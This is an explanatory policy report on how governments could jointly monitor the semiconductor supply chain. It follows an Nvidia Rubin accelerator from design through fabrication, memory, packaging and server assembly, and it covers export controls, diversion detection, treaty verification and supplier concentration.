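# Multilateral monitoring of the semiconductor supply chain

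## What is being monitored, and for what purpose

Multilateral monitoring of the semiconductor supply chain means that several governments pool what they know about how many chips the world makes, which factories make them, and who ends up with them. No single government can find this out alone, because each has good records only of what happens on its own soil. An advanced chip may draw on machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan, raw materials from China, a factory in Taiwan, a packaging plant in Malaysia and a designer in the United States. The consulting firm Accenture estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites that figure to explain why one country's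 rules fall short.

### From design to server

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit, in advanced cases with billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Factories build many copies of a circuit side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. In everyday speech, "chip" can mean either the bare die or the die in its finished casing, which makes counts of chips ambiguous. An AI accelerator, a chip for training or running AI models, is usually sold as a package that holds at least one processor die and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each made of several memory dies. The same output therefore gives very different totals depending on whether one counts wafers started, dies cut or accelerators sold.

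The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) divides semiconductor production into three stages in *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. The first is design, in which engineers decide what the chip must do, lay out the circuit with specialised software, and test the layout before the chip is made. They rarely start from scratch, since they can license ready-made blocks for common functions from other companies. Design needs little machinery, yet it accounts for about half of the industry's added value. It produces a set of files, which can cross a border without passing through customs.

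Fabrication turns the design into circuits on a wafer and accounts for nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending. The factory, or fab, deposits a thin film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive material, and prints a pattern on it with light, a step called lithography. It then etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, implants charged atoms to change how the silicon conducts, strips off the coating, polishes the surface, and starts the next layer. The process requires blank wafers, specialised gases and chemicals, and a different kind of machine for nearly every step. The suppliers of these materials and machines form a separate industry, and most of them specialise narrowly.

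In the last stage, packaging and testing, manufacturers cut the wafer into dies, mount each die in a protective casing with electrical connections, and test it for defects. This stage adds only about 5 per cent of the value, but it matters more for monitoring than its share of the value because it turns wafers into working chips that can be counted.

Different kinds of firms do this work. A fabless company, such as Nvidia, designs and sells chips but owns no fab. A foundry, such as the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes chips to other companies' designs. Packaging companies mount and test the chips. The term for such a firm in American rules is OSAT, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. Integrated manufacturers can do everything from design to packaging themselves, and some carmakers and phone makers design chips only for their own products. These categories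 sometimes overlap. TSMC, for example, also does much of the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need.

After packaging, server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro install the accelerators in the machines that fill data centres. Some customers buy directly from the chip designer or the server builder. Others buy through a few large distributors, which mostly supply small resellers scattered around the world. The supply chain, which narrows to a few firms in the middle, therefore widens again at the end.

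### Why governments take an interest

Carmakers and electronics firms cannot finish their products without chips. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* warns that a shortage can cut output sharply in those industries and then spread to the wider economy. During the 2026 memory shortage, for example, an executive of the German engineering firm Bosch told a conference in November that higher memory prices would cost the group about €2 billion worldwide, as reported in Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026). Cloud companies and AI customers had secured most of the supply through long-term contracts, which left other buyers with 60 to 70 per cent of what they had asked for. A new memory fab takes 18 months to two years to bring into production, so new factories could not quickly relieve the shortage. Phone makers were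 also affected, and *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) describes the effect on the main processors in smartphones.

AI caused that shortage, and it is also why chips have become a security matter. *Chips act 2.0* (European Parliament Research, 2026) forecasts that AI-related chips will make up more than 70 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2030. Training the most capable models takes thousands of accelerators working together, and the same computing power can serve a hospital, a search engine or an army. American policy therefore aims to deny China the computing power for next-generation AI and advanced military capabilities, according to *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026). Park adds that Washington can do little to slow China without the allied countries that make memory and chipmaking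 equipment, and that some firms in those countries depend heavily on Chinese customers.

### Monitoring and control

Monitoring means knowing what firms make and where it goes, while control means deciding who may have it. People often confuse the two because the best-known American rules on chips are controls that need monitoring in order to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the US restrictions on AI chips presuppose that someone can check who is using a chip after its sale and notice when it is diverted through a third country. The restrictions themselves don't provide a way to do either. Monitoring can also occur without controls, as when the OECD collects figures on factory capacity.

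The distinction between monitoring and control has some political importance. Malaysia or China could in principle report what its factories make without endorsing Washington's view of who should be allowed to buy it. Either might still decline, since figures supplied for monitoring can later be used for control, and a government that expects this has good reason to withhold them.

The main instrument of control is the export licence, a government document that permits one specific export transaction. About 95 per cent of the items that leave the United States do not need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, defines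 the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. The company that pays for the goods may be the end user, but a freight forwarder or other middleman cannot be. BIS also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and individuals reasonably believed to act against US national security or foreign policy interests, or to pose a significant risk of doing so. A supplier must obtain a licence before sending a listed party the goods that its entry covers. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) give the most common policy on such applications as a "presumption of denial", so a listing often has much the same effect as a ban.

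The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the Entity List in 1997 to keep goods away from weapons of mass destruction programmes. The list now includes major Chinese technology firms such as Huawei. It does not automatically cover a listed firm's separately incorporated subsidiaries, so setting up a new company can be a way around the restrictions. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to extend the restrictions to certain affiliates, then suspended it. The suspension lasts until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

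China also licenses exports. In April 2025 it put 16 American entities on its own list and barred exports to them of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It has suspended those measures, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, a near-total ban on sending the United States dual-use goods related to gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use as wafer materials. The clause containing that ban also orders stricter checks on the end users of graphite, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese official reviewing a graphite shipment and an American official reviewing a crate of accelerators both start with the buyer's statement of where the goods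 will go.

### Three reasons to monitor

Governments might want to monitor the chip supply chain to get early warning of shortages, detect diversion, or verify an international agreement on AI. These purposes require different data, and a system that serves one well may be nearly useless for another, though advocates of monitoring sometimes treat them as one project.

**Early warning** requires knowing, for example, which other fabs could make the same chips if an earthquake closed one Japanese fab for three months, and how long customers' stocks would last. This takes recent data on capacities, inventories and order books for each type of chip. The data can be totals that don't show which customer bought which item.

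National totals, however, are too coarse to show whether other fabs could replace one that fails. The OECD's database of the world's fab capacity places nearly 90 per cent of it in five economies: China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States. But a fab that specialises in power chips cannot switch to advanced processors or memory. The OECD concludes that governments still lack good enough data to answer the important questions. The European Commission seems to agree. Its June 2026 proposal to revise the EU's chip law responds in part to poor crisis readiness, and its preferred remedies include better supply-chain intelligence, according to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026).

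**Detecting diversion** means finding goods that have moved to a user or country other than the one the exporter declared or the government permitted. An investigator might need to establish whether the 2,000 accelerators that BIS licensed for a data centre in Malaysia are still in that building, and who is using them. This requires serial numbers, addresses and the name of every owner along the way, which industry totals don't provide.

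*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides the task into checking where the chips are, who has acquired them, and what they are computing. Even checking their location is difficult. BIS knows from licence applications and export filings how many chips went to a customer over time, but those records do not show what is on the premises today. A visit is not conclusive either. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with links to Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China, in which dummy machines with copied serial-number stickers stood in for the real ones during an inspection.

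A customer barred from buying a chip can also rent it over the internet while the chip stays where it is supposed to be. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses both onward shipment and remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the rule adds licence requirements for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because they might be diverted elsewhere, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. The rule also requires a licence when an exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Investigators would need the data centre's customer accounts to detect a breach of this second requirement, because even a perfect record of chip locations would not reveal one.

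**Verifying an agreement on AI** is the most demanding purpose, and for now it is hypothetical. Verification here means "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules" (Heim et al., 2025). Several researchers have proposed treaties that would limit the training of the most powerful models, and in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in the newsletter Amodo, argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without having to trust each other.

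Counting chips is attractive for this purpose because large AI training is hard to do in secret. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial installation with a power supply, cooling and networking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes verification methods in its *Summary* (2026). The low-tech option is for international inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing that inspectors continuously monitor how each declared site uses its chips.

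A treaty inspector must determine whether any party holds enough undeclared accelerators to train a model that the agreement forbids. This requires accounting for nearly every chip, including those a country made for itself and never exported and those bought years before the treaty, whereas an export investigator can do useful work by catching one smuggler. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how far current tracking falls short of that. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

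Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track new chips reliably because so few companies can make them. They expect an agreement to fail first because small hidden stocks of old chips would be too hard to find. They considered only technical feasibility, not law, commercial secrecy or sovereignty, which seem most likely to stall a scheme that includes both the United States and China.

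Avellar and Grunewald hope that methods developed for export enforcement could later serve a treaty. This is plausible for the methods, since a serial number is equally useful to any inspector. The institution would be harder to reuse. BIS can run a private chip database for its own purposes, but China would have little reason to accept that database as proof of American compliance or to add its own chips to it.

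## One AI chip followed across borders

Nvidia's Rubin graphics processing unit (GPU) is a current AI accelerator, and its route crosses most of the borders that matter for monitoring. Nvidia designs the Rubin in the United States and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. By 1 December 2026, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks of Rubins a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a report from the Korean news site iNews24. A rack is a server cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. The standard model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, so 1,000 of these racks would contain 72,000.

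Each Rubin accelerator contains at least 106 pieces of silicon, made in factories in at least two countries. Nvidia puts two processor dies, with a total of 336 billion transistors, in one package with up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The memory comes in eight stacks, each with twelve memory dies on top of a base die that handles the stack's connections to the processor. The package therefore has 96 memory dies and eight base dies in addition to the two processor dies.

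### From design to finished wafer

Nvidia's engineers design chips with software that comes mostly from two Californian companies, Synopsys and Cadence. The software needs data on what the foundry can make, so TSMC gives its customers confidential files that describe its manufacturing process. It also certifies design tools and publishes recommended ways of using them. Taiwanese know-how therefore enters the United States before the chip design leaves the country.

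The finished layout then goes to Taiwan as a set of files, a step engineers call tape-out. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that six chips of the Rubin generation had reached TSMC and were being tested before trial production. American export rules treat sending controlled technology abroad as an export even when it is sent electronically, and some transfers need a licence. Customs services are not involved in this step, so the main records are the two companies' contracts and computer logs.

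TSMC uses the files to make photomasks, patterned plates that each carry one layer of the circuit. It also needs blank wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats them. Japanese companies are important suppliers of both. TSMC's 2022 annual report named its main suppliers, including Shin-Etsu Handotai and Sumco for wafers, and JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm for lithographic materials. The 2024 report uses letters instead of names, from "A Company" to "Y Company".

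Outsiders therefore have less information than they did four years ago. TSMC buys wafers from several suppliers, and only its records could show whether a particular Rubin began on a Japanese wafer. Japan's trade ministry requires export licenses for resists made for the most advanced lithography, while plain silicon wafers generally need only ordinary customs papers. Either way, a Japanese official can see how much a company shipped to TSMC but not which chips TSMC made with it, and one bottle of resist can coat wafers for many customers.

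The machine that prints the finest layers comes from the Dutch company ASML. It uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength allows very small patterns. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the strength of ASML's EUV business in 2025 to sales of one model, the NXE:3800E. These machines can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, which is why Nvidia built the Rubin from two linked processor dies, each about as large as the machine allows.

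An EUV machine needs an export licence to go from the Netherlands to Taiwan. The Independent reported that the Dutch government announced further restrictions on chipmaking machines in 2023 and later expanded them. The licence file records the buyer and the intended use, so it is one of the more informative documents on the route. It is less useful for monitoring chips, because the machine crosses the border once and then prints them for years. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and a Dutch licence file doesn't link a machine to any of them. ASML can see somewhat more than the Dutch government because its engineers service and upgrade machines in customers' fabs.

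The machine has its own supply chain. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* puts the company's suppliers at 5,100, so even a complete record of what enters Taiwan would leave out the earlier stages of that chain.

TSMC builds up the circuit layer by layer in its fab over several months. The Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The figure is a generation name and doesn't measure any part of the chip. TSMC tracks wafers closely at this stage because a fault in one machine can spoil a whole batch, and it is extending its factory software into packaging so that it can manage production from wafer to die. It probably has the best records of any single party for this part of the route. It keeps them to find defects and would have commercial reasons not to share them, since they would also show how many good chips it gets from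 each wafer.

### Memory, packaging and testing

A processor like the Rubin can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. High-bandwidth memory reduces this problem by stacking memory dies, running vertical wires through them, and placing the stack beside the processor. The distance is short enough for thousands of connections to work in parallel. Each Rubin can move up to 22 terabytes a second to and from its memory, 2.8 times as much as Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation.

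The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix both supply memory for the Rubin. Each GPU uses eight stacks of memory, so a rack needs 576 stacks and a monthly output of 1,000 racks needs 576,000. SK hynix announced in 2024 that it would work with TSMC on the base die for this generation of memory, so the die can travel from Taiwan to South Korea and return as the bottom layer of a finished stack. A Taiwanese customs official would see a small logic chip leave and an expensive memory product arrive, with no sign that the product contains the chip.

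Payment can also take a different route from the goods. Nvidia buys memory from the Korean manufacturers, but the stacks have to go to the packaging plant in Taiwan. The invoice may therefore go to California while the export declaration lists Taiwan as the destination. Both documents are correct, but an analyst who had only one of them would map the supply chain incorrectly.

Advanced packaging joins the parts. TSMC calls its method CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", and Notebookcheck identifies the version used for the Rubin as CoWoS-L. TSMC first makes an interposer, a thin layer of wiring with small silicon bridges embedded where the connections must be densest. It sets the processor dies and memory stacks on the interposer, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the rest of the server. The interposer's area is about four times the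 largest area a lithography machine can print at once, up from 3.3 times for Blackwell. Ordinary packaging plants do not have the equipment for this process.

Packaging is especially useful for counting because it is the first stage at which the accelerator exists as a single object. Before then, the processor dies and memory stacks are in different places, and some will never become accelerators. Routes also converge at packaging. Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that TSMC's Arizona fab turned out some of its first processors for the GB300, a Blackwell-generation product, in July 2026, but that the chips still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging before anyone could use them.

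This may change as capacity grows elsewhere. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia has announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, advanced packaging, testing and optical parts. The extra supply should arrive in 2027 and 2028. Monitoring would become harder if packaging spread to more companies and countries, but the deals also give Nvidia contracts at nearly every stage, so it can see more of its own supply chain than most chip designers can.

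Manufacturers test the silicon at least twice. They probe the dies while they are still on the wafer, to avoid packaging defective ones, then test the completed accelerator. King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese testing company, has done much of the final testing for Nvidia's earlier accelerators. The final test shows how many accelerators work, which nobody can calculate exactly from the number of wafers that entered the fab. Companies guard test results because the results also reveal how well the manufacturing process works.

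### Server assembly and delivery

Server builders assemble the accelerators into racks. In June 2026, Foxconn and its subsidiary Foxconn Industrial Internet said at a trade show in Taipei that production of Nvidia's Vera Rubin products was going smoothly and that they expected to ship before the end of September (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn says Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI products remain on track*). By late August, Vera Rubin was entering deployment, and Taiwan's server makers were filling the gap before volume production with older Nvidia systems, general-purpose servers and machines built around Google's and Amazon's own chips (Lee, 2026, *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*). The same factories therefore handle accelerators from several competing designers.

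The NVL72 rack combines 72 Rubins with 36 general-purpose processors and the networking chips that let the rack work as one large accelerator. Nvidia treats the rack as the basic unit of the system. Assembly takes place in Taiwan and other countries, including Mexico and the United States. When the accelerators leave the factory inside a rack, customs services classify the shipment as computer equipment, so the figures for trade in chips no longer include them.

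The final paperwork depends on the destination. Mistral, a French AI company, is adding thousands of Rubins to its capacity in Europe, according to Nvidia. Those machines must clear European customs, and American export rules still apply to them after they arrive. Racks bound for the United States are subject to a different rule. Washington has put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips and the products that contain them, but exempts imports for designated domestic uses, according to TSMC's 2025 annual report. An importer who wants the exemption must therefore tell American customs what the goods will be used for, as well as what they are. Although the tariff exists for trade reasons, an export investigator would also want that statement of intended use.

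The table lists the handovers for a typical Rubin chip. American rules appear at several of them because Washington also controls some goods made abroad with American technology.

| Handover | What moves | Whose law applies | Documents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer to foundry (US to Taiwan) | Design files | US export rules on technology | Contract, transfer log, sometimes a licence; no customs declaration | Nvidia, TSMC |
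| Materials supplier to foundry (Japan to Taiwan) | Blank wafers, photoresist | Japanese export law, Taiwanese import law | Invoice, customs declarations, a licence for listed resists | Supplier, TSMC, both customs services |
| Machine maker to foundry (Netherlands to Taiwan) | EUV machine, later spare parts and upgrades | EU and Dutch export law, US rules on some parts, Taiwanese import law | Export licence, end-user statement, customs declarations, service records | ASML, Dutch officials, TSMC, Taiwanese customs |
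| Memory maker to packaging plant (South Korea to Taiwan) | High-bandwidth memory stacks | South Korean export law, Taiwanese import law, US rules in some cases | Invoice to the buyer, customs declarations | Memory maker, Nvidia, TSMC, both customs services |
| Fab to packaging plant (within Taiwan) | Finished wafers | Taiwanese domestic law | TSMC's production records; no export declaration | TSMC |
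| Packaging plant to tester (within Taiwan) | Packaged accelerators | Taiwanese domestic law | Delivery note, test results | TSMC, the tester, Nvidia |
| Tester to server builder (within Taiwan or abroad) | Working accelerators with serial numbers | Taiwanese export law if they leave the island, US export rules | Invoice, list of serial numbers, customs declarations for shipments abroad | Nvidia, server builder, customs services for shipments abroad |
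| Server builder to data centre (often across a border) | Complete racks | Export law where the rack was assembled, import law at the destination, US export rules | Invoice, customs declarations, a licence for some destinations, installation record | Server builder, buyer, data centre operator, customs services |

Two of the eight handovers happen entirely within Taiwan. At these steps, dies become accelerators and the number of working units becomes known. No foreign government routinely receives a record of either handover, and Taiwan's own customs service may not see much more, since nothing crosses a border. A monitoring system that relied only on trade documents would miss the best place to count accelerators.

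### Where Malaysia and China come in

None of the main steps in making a Rubin takes place in Malaysia or mainland China, as far as the makers' public documents show. TSMC's fab in Nanjing makes older generations of chips. China mostly plays a supporting role, supplying raw materials to the companies that make wafers, chemicals and machines, and making many of the circuit boards, cables and optical parts that go into AI servers. Foxconn Industrial Internet, one of the two companies preparing the first Rubin racks, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange but has factories in several countries.

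Malaysia usually comes at the end of the supply chain, as a place where finished accelerators are used. Some Malaysian companies also assemble AI servers, but the country's large packaging industry mainly handles other kinds of chips. That could change if Nvidia's suppliers put some of their new packaging and testing capacity there.

An ordinary chip can take nearly the opposite route. The German company Infineon, for example, makes wafers in Dresden and has a large packaging plant in Melaka, Malaysia. Suppose it makes a chip that controls a washing machine's motor. The finished wafers go by air to Melaka, where workers package and test the chips. Malaysian customs can see wafers come in and packaged chips go out. A distributor, perhaps in Singapore, then sells the chips to an appliance factory in China.

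Chinese customs may follow these chips fairly closely. A factory that assembles goods for export can import parts duty-free if it accounts for what it brought in and what it sent out. This gives officials a record linking imported chips to exported washing machines, at least in total. But once the machines leave China, the chips inside them no longer appear in anyone's chip figures. Nobody records a serial number for each chip, and doing so would hardly be worthwhile for a part that costs a few dollars.

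The six countries therefore matter for different reasons. A system for early warning of shortages would need Malaysia and China to take part from the start, because the chips whose shortage stops a car or appliance factory are often cheap ones that pass through both countries. A system that counted only Nvidia's newest accelerators could begin with records from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and would need Malaysia mainly to track the chips after delivery. It would not cover the accelerators that Chinese companies such as Huawei design and have made in China. Those chips take a separate route, and Beijing has far more access to records of that route than any other government does.

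### The view from each point on the route

Nvidia knows more about the Rubin's route than anyone else because it commissions the wafers, buys the memory and sells the finished chip. It knows less about what happens after the sale, because many of its direct customers are server builders and distributors. In its accounts for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, Nvidia had to estimate how much of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from buyers elsewhere. Nvidia's *Segment Information* attributes 76 per cent of that revenue to end customers in the United States and Europe.

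Those accounts also sort revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which may not be where the chips go. If an American cloud company ordered racks for a data centre in Malaysia, the sale would still count as American.

TSMC knows what it made and which company ordered it, but it tells investors that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ultimately uses the products. It also warns that a foundry may be unable to check for itself whether a chip has the features that would bring it under export controls. The problem is real, although a company warning its shareholders about legal risk has some reason to stress what it can't know. In October 2024, after the chips had shipped, TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company or ended up in that company's product.

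A packaging or testing company can count working accelerators and knows where to send them next, but it does not need to know which data centre will run them. Each customs service sees the goods that cross its own border, under whatever description the trader gives. It does not see the design files, movements between plants in Taiwan, or a second sale after the goods arrive. A data centre operator can count the machines in its own building but cannot tell how many others exist.

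Putting all these records in one place would help, but they identify and measure the goods in different ways. TSMC tracks wafers by production lot, the memory makers count stacks, Nvidia uses serial numbers for accelerators, Foxconn ships racks, and customs services record weight and value. To follow one Rubin from wafer to data centre, somebody would have to match the lot number to the serial number and the serial number to the rack. The companies hold the information for most of those matches, but no government on the route routinely collects all of it.

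## What each country supplies, and how hard it is to replace

A country's share of the market is a poor guide to how much trouble its loss would cause the chip industry. The disruption to helium supplies in 2026 was a test of this. Fabs use helium to cool wafers, among other things, and Qatar provided 33 per cent of the world's supply in 2025, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. In early March 2026, Iranian strikes stopped most production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas site. TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026) estimates the loss at 27 to 30 per cent of world supply. South Korea looked especially vulnerable because it imported about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar (Fortune, 2026).

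Chip production continued despite the loss of nearly a third of the global supply of helium, which has no good substitute. Ten weeks into the shutdown, the research firm TechInsights saw little effect on costs. TSMC recycles 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses and keeps large stocks, while Samsung and SK hynix also had American suppliers. An estimate in The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* put Korean chipmakers' stocks at up to six months. If that is right, ten weeks was too short to show how they would cope with a permanent loss.

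How hard an input is to replace depends mainly on whether anyone else makes it, how long stocks last, and how long a buyer needs to qualify a substitute. Qualifying a material or machine means testing it until the chipmaker is confident it won't spoil wafers. Companies seldom publish how long this takes, so any ranking of how hard inputs are to replace is partly guesswork.

A country's share also depends on what is counted. Counting firms by headquarters shows which government can most easily give them orders, while counting factories by location shows what a war or an earthquake could interrupt. For example, Amkor, the world's second-largest packaging company, has its headquarters in Arizona but most of its factories in Asia.

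### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share in per cent, s₂ the second firm's, and so on. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten firms of equal size score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

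The table shows this for foundries and makers of chipmaking machines. The foundry shares come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The machine makers' shares come from Tung's *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) and are shares of the ten largest firms' combined sales. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore, and the book argues for Taiwan's importance, but most of its tables reproduce figures from market researchers.

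| Foundry, second quarter of 2026 | Share (%) | Share squared | Machine maker, third quarter of 2025 | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5 | 5,256 | ASML (Netherlands) | 25.1 | 630 |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 5.9 | 35 | Applied Materials (US) | 19.4 | 376 |
| SMIC (China) | 5.4 | 29 | Lam Research (US) | 15.2 | 231 |
| UMC (Taiwan) | 3.9 | 15 | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 12.2 | 149 |
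| GlobalFoundries (US) | 3.2 | 10 | KLA (US) | 9.2 | 85 |
| Next five firms, squared separately | 5.5 | 8 | Next five firms, squared separately | 19.1 | 78 |
| **Herfindahl index** | | **about 5,350** | | | **about 1,550** |

Foundry work is as concentrated as a market with fewer than two equal-sized firms, while the machine market is as concentrated as one with six or seven. Including smaller machine makers would lower the machine market's score slightly. The same sum over the 20 largest firms in 2024 is about 1,350.

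The lower score for machines is misleading, however, because it combines machines that cannot substitute for one another. A fab that loses its supplier of lithography machines cannot use etching machines instead, even if five companies sell them. The index for EUV machines alone is 10,000.

Grouping the same ten machine makers by country raises the score from 1,550 to about 3,280, because Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are all American. The country-level score is probably better for a government worried about export controls, since one US rule can affect all three firms at once.

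### Japan

Japan's strongest position is in materials that cost little compared with the chips made from them. The trade association SEMI put the world market for chipmaking materials at $73.2 billion in 2025. TSMC alone had more revenue than that in the first half of 2026.

Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm) have about three-quarters of the market for high-end photoresists, by Tung's account, and a near-monopoly in resists for EUV. A fab tunes its exposure, baking and etching steps to the resist it uses, and would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another. Resist also deteriorates in storage, which limits how much a fab can stockpile. EUV resist is probably the Japanese product chipmakers would find hardest to replace quickly.

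Silicon wafers are easier to replace. Shin-Etsu and Sumco lead the market, but Taiwan's GlobalWafers is also a large supplier. TSMC makes each of its wafer suppliers pass a quality certification and audits them periodically, so it has already qualified alternatives. But the smaller suppliers could hardly produce enough to make up for the loss of the two largest at short notice.

Investors sometimes ignore this difference. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported the Hong Kong financial firm Futu's assessment that even TSMC could not run its factories without Shin-Etsu Chemical and JSR. That is plausible for resist in the short run, but much less so for wafers. According to the same article, another Japanese firm, Tekscend, has about 25 per cent of the photomask market for processes of 2 nanometres and below. This is a strong position, but other firms supply the rest of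 the market.

Japan also makes many of the machines used before and after lithography. Tokyo Electron's machines spread resist on wafers and develop the pattern after exposure, and advanced fabs have few alternatives. Screen makes cleaning machines, Advantest makes chip testers, and Disco makes machines that grind and cut wafers. Japanese firms had 24.1 per cent of the top ten machine makers' combined sales in the third quarter of 2025. In packaging, Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film for the substrates under high-end processors.

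National totals can hide what a country supplies and how hard it is to replace. A Boston Consulting Group table that Tung reprints gives Japan only 12 per cent of the value added in chipmaking materials in 2022, against 28 per cent for Taiwan. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the list of suppliers, and seem to reflect where fabs buy materials more than who makes them.

### The Netherlands

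ASML is the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to its *Strategic report*. It delivered 48 of them in 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026), out of the 300 new lithography machines it sold that year (ASML, 2026). A new supplier would need years to develop a competing machine.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, print most of the layers in the world's chips. ASML leads the market for them too, but Japan's Nikon and Canon also make them. Nikon is ASML's only established rival in immersion DUV machines, which hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

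DUV can partly substitute for EUV. A fab can print a fine pattern with several DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure, though the extra masks and steps add cost and usually produce more faulty chips. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes its most advanced processors this way because China cannot buy EUV machines. The method is a poor substitute, but it may be enough for a buyer who cares more about having chips than about their price.

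The loss of ASML would hurt existing fabs slowly. About 95 per cent of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and they would keep working until they needed parts or repairs that fabs could not get elsewhere. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales. The company warns investors that customers may do more of this work themselves or hire other suppliers. That seems plausible for a 1990s machine but much harder for an EUV machine, which is one reason servicing machines in China is in dispute.

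Upgrades can raise the output of machines already installed. ASML's NXE:3800E prints 220 wafers an hour, 37 per cent more than the previous model, and in 2025 ASML upgraded machines in customers' fabs to the same standard. Officials who counted machines only at the border would miss this extra capacity.

### Taiwan

TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 55.4 per cent in 2022 to 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, forecast a share of only 44 per cent for 2026, using a wider definition of a foundry that includes companies making non-memory chips to their own designs. TSMC's lead is larger in advanced chips, which neither percentage measures separately.

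Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC, and both brought chips made with 2-nanometre processes to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But producing enough advanced chips is harder than bringing one to market. TSMC has raised its 3-nanometre target to 165,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng. AI accelerators were moving to the 3-nanometre process in 2026, and Tung describes TSMC as temporarily its only supplier in practice.

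Customers also cannot send the same design to another foundry unchanged. Engineers settle most designs one to three years before production, using circuit blocks made for a particular foundry's processes. TSMC and its partners offer around 93,000 such blocks. A company that left TSMC would have to find equivalents at Samsung or Intel, or redesign those parts of the chip, and then test everything again. It would probably wait at least a year for its first chips, even if the new foundry had spare capacity.

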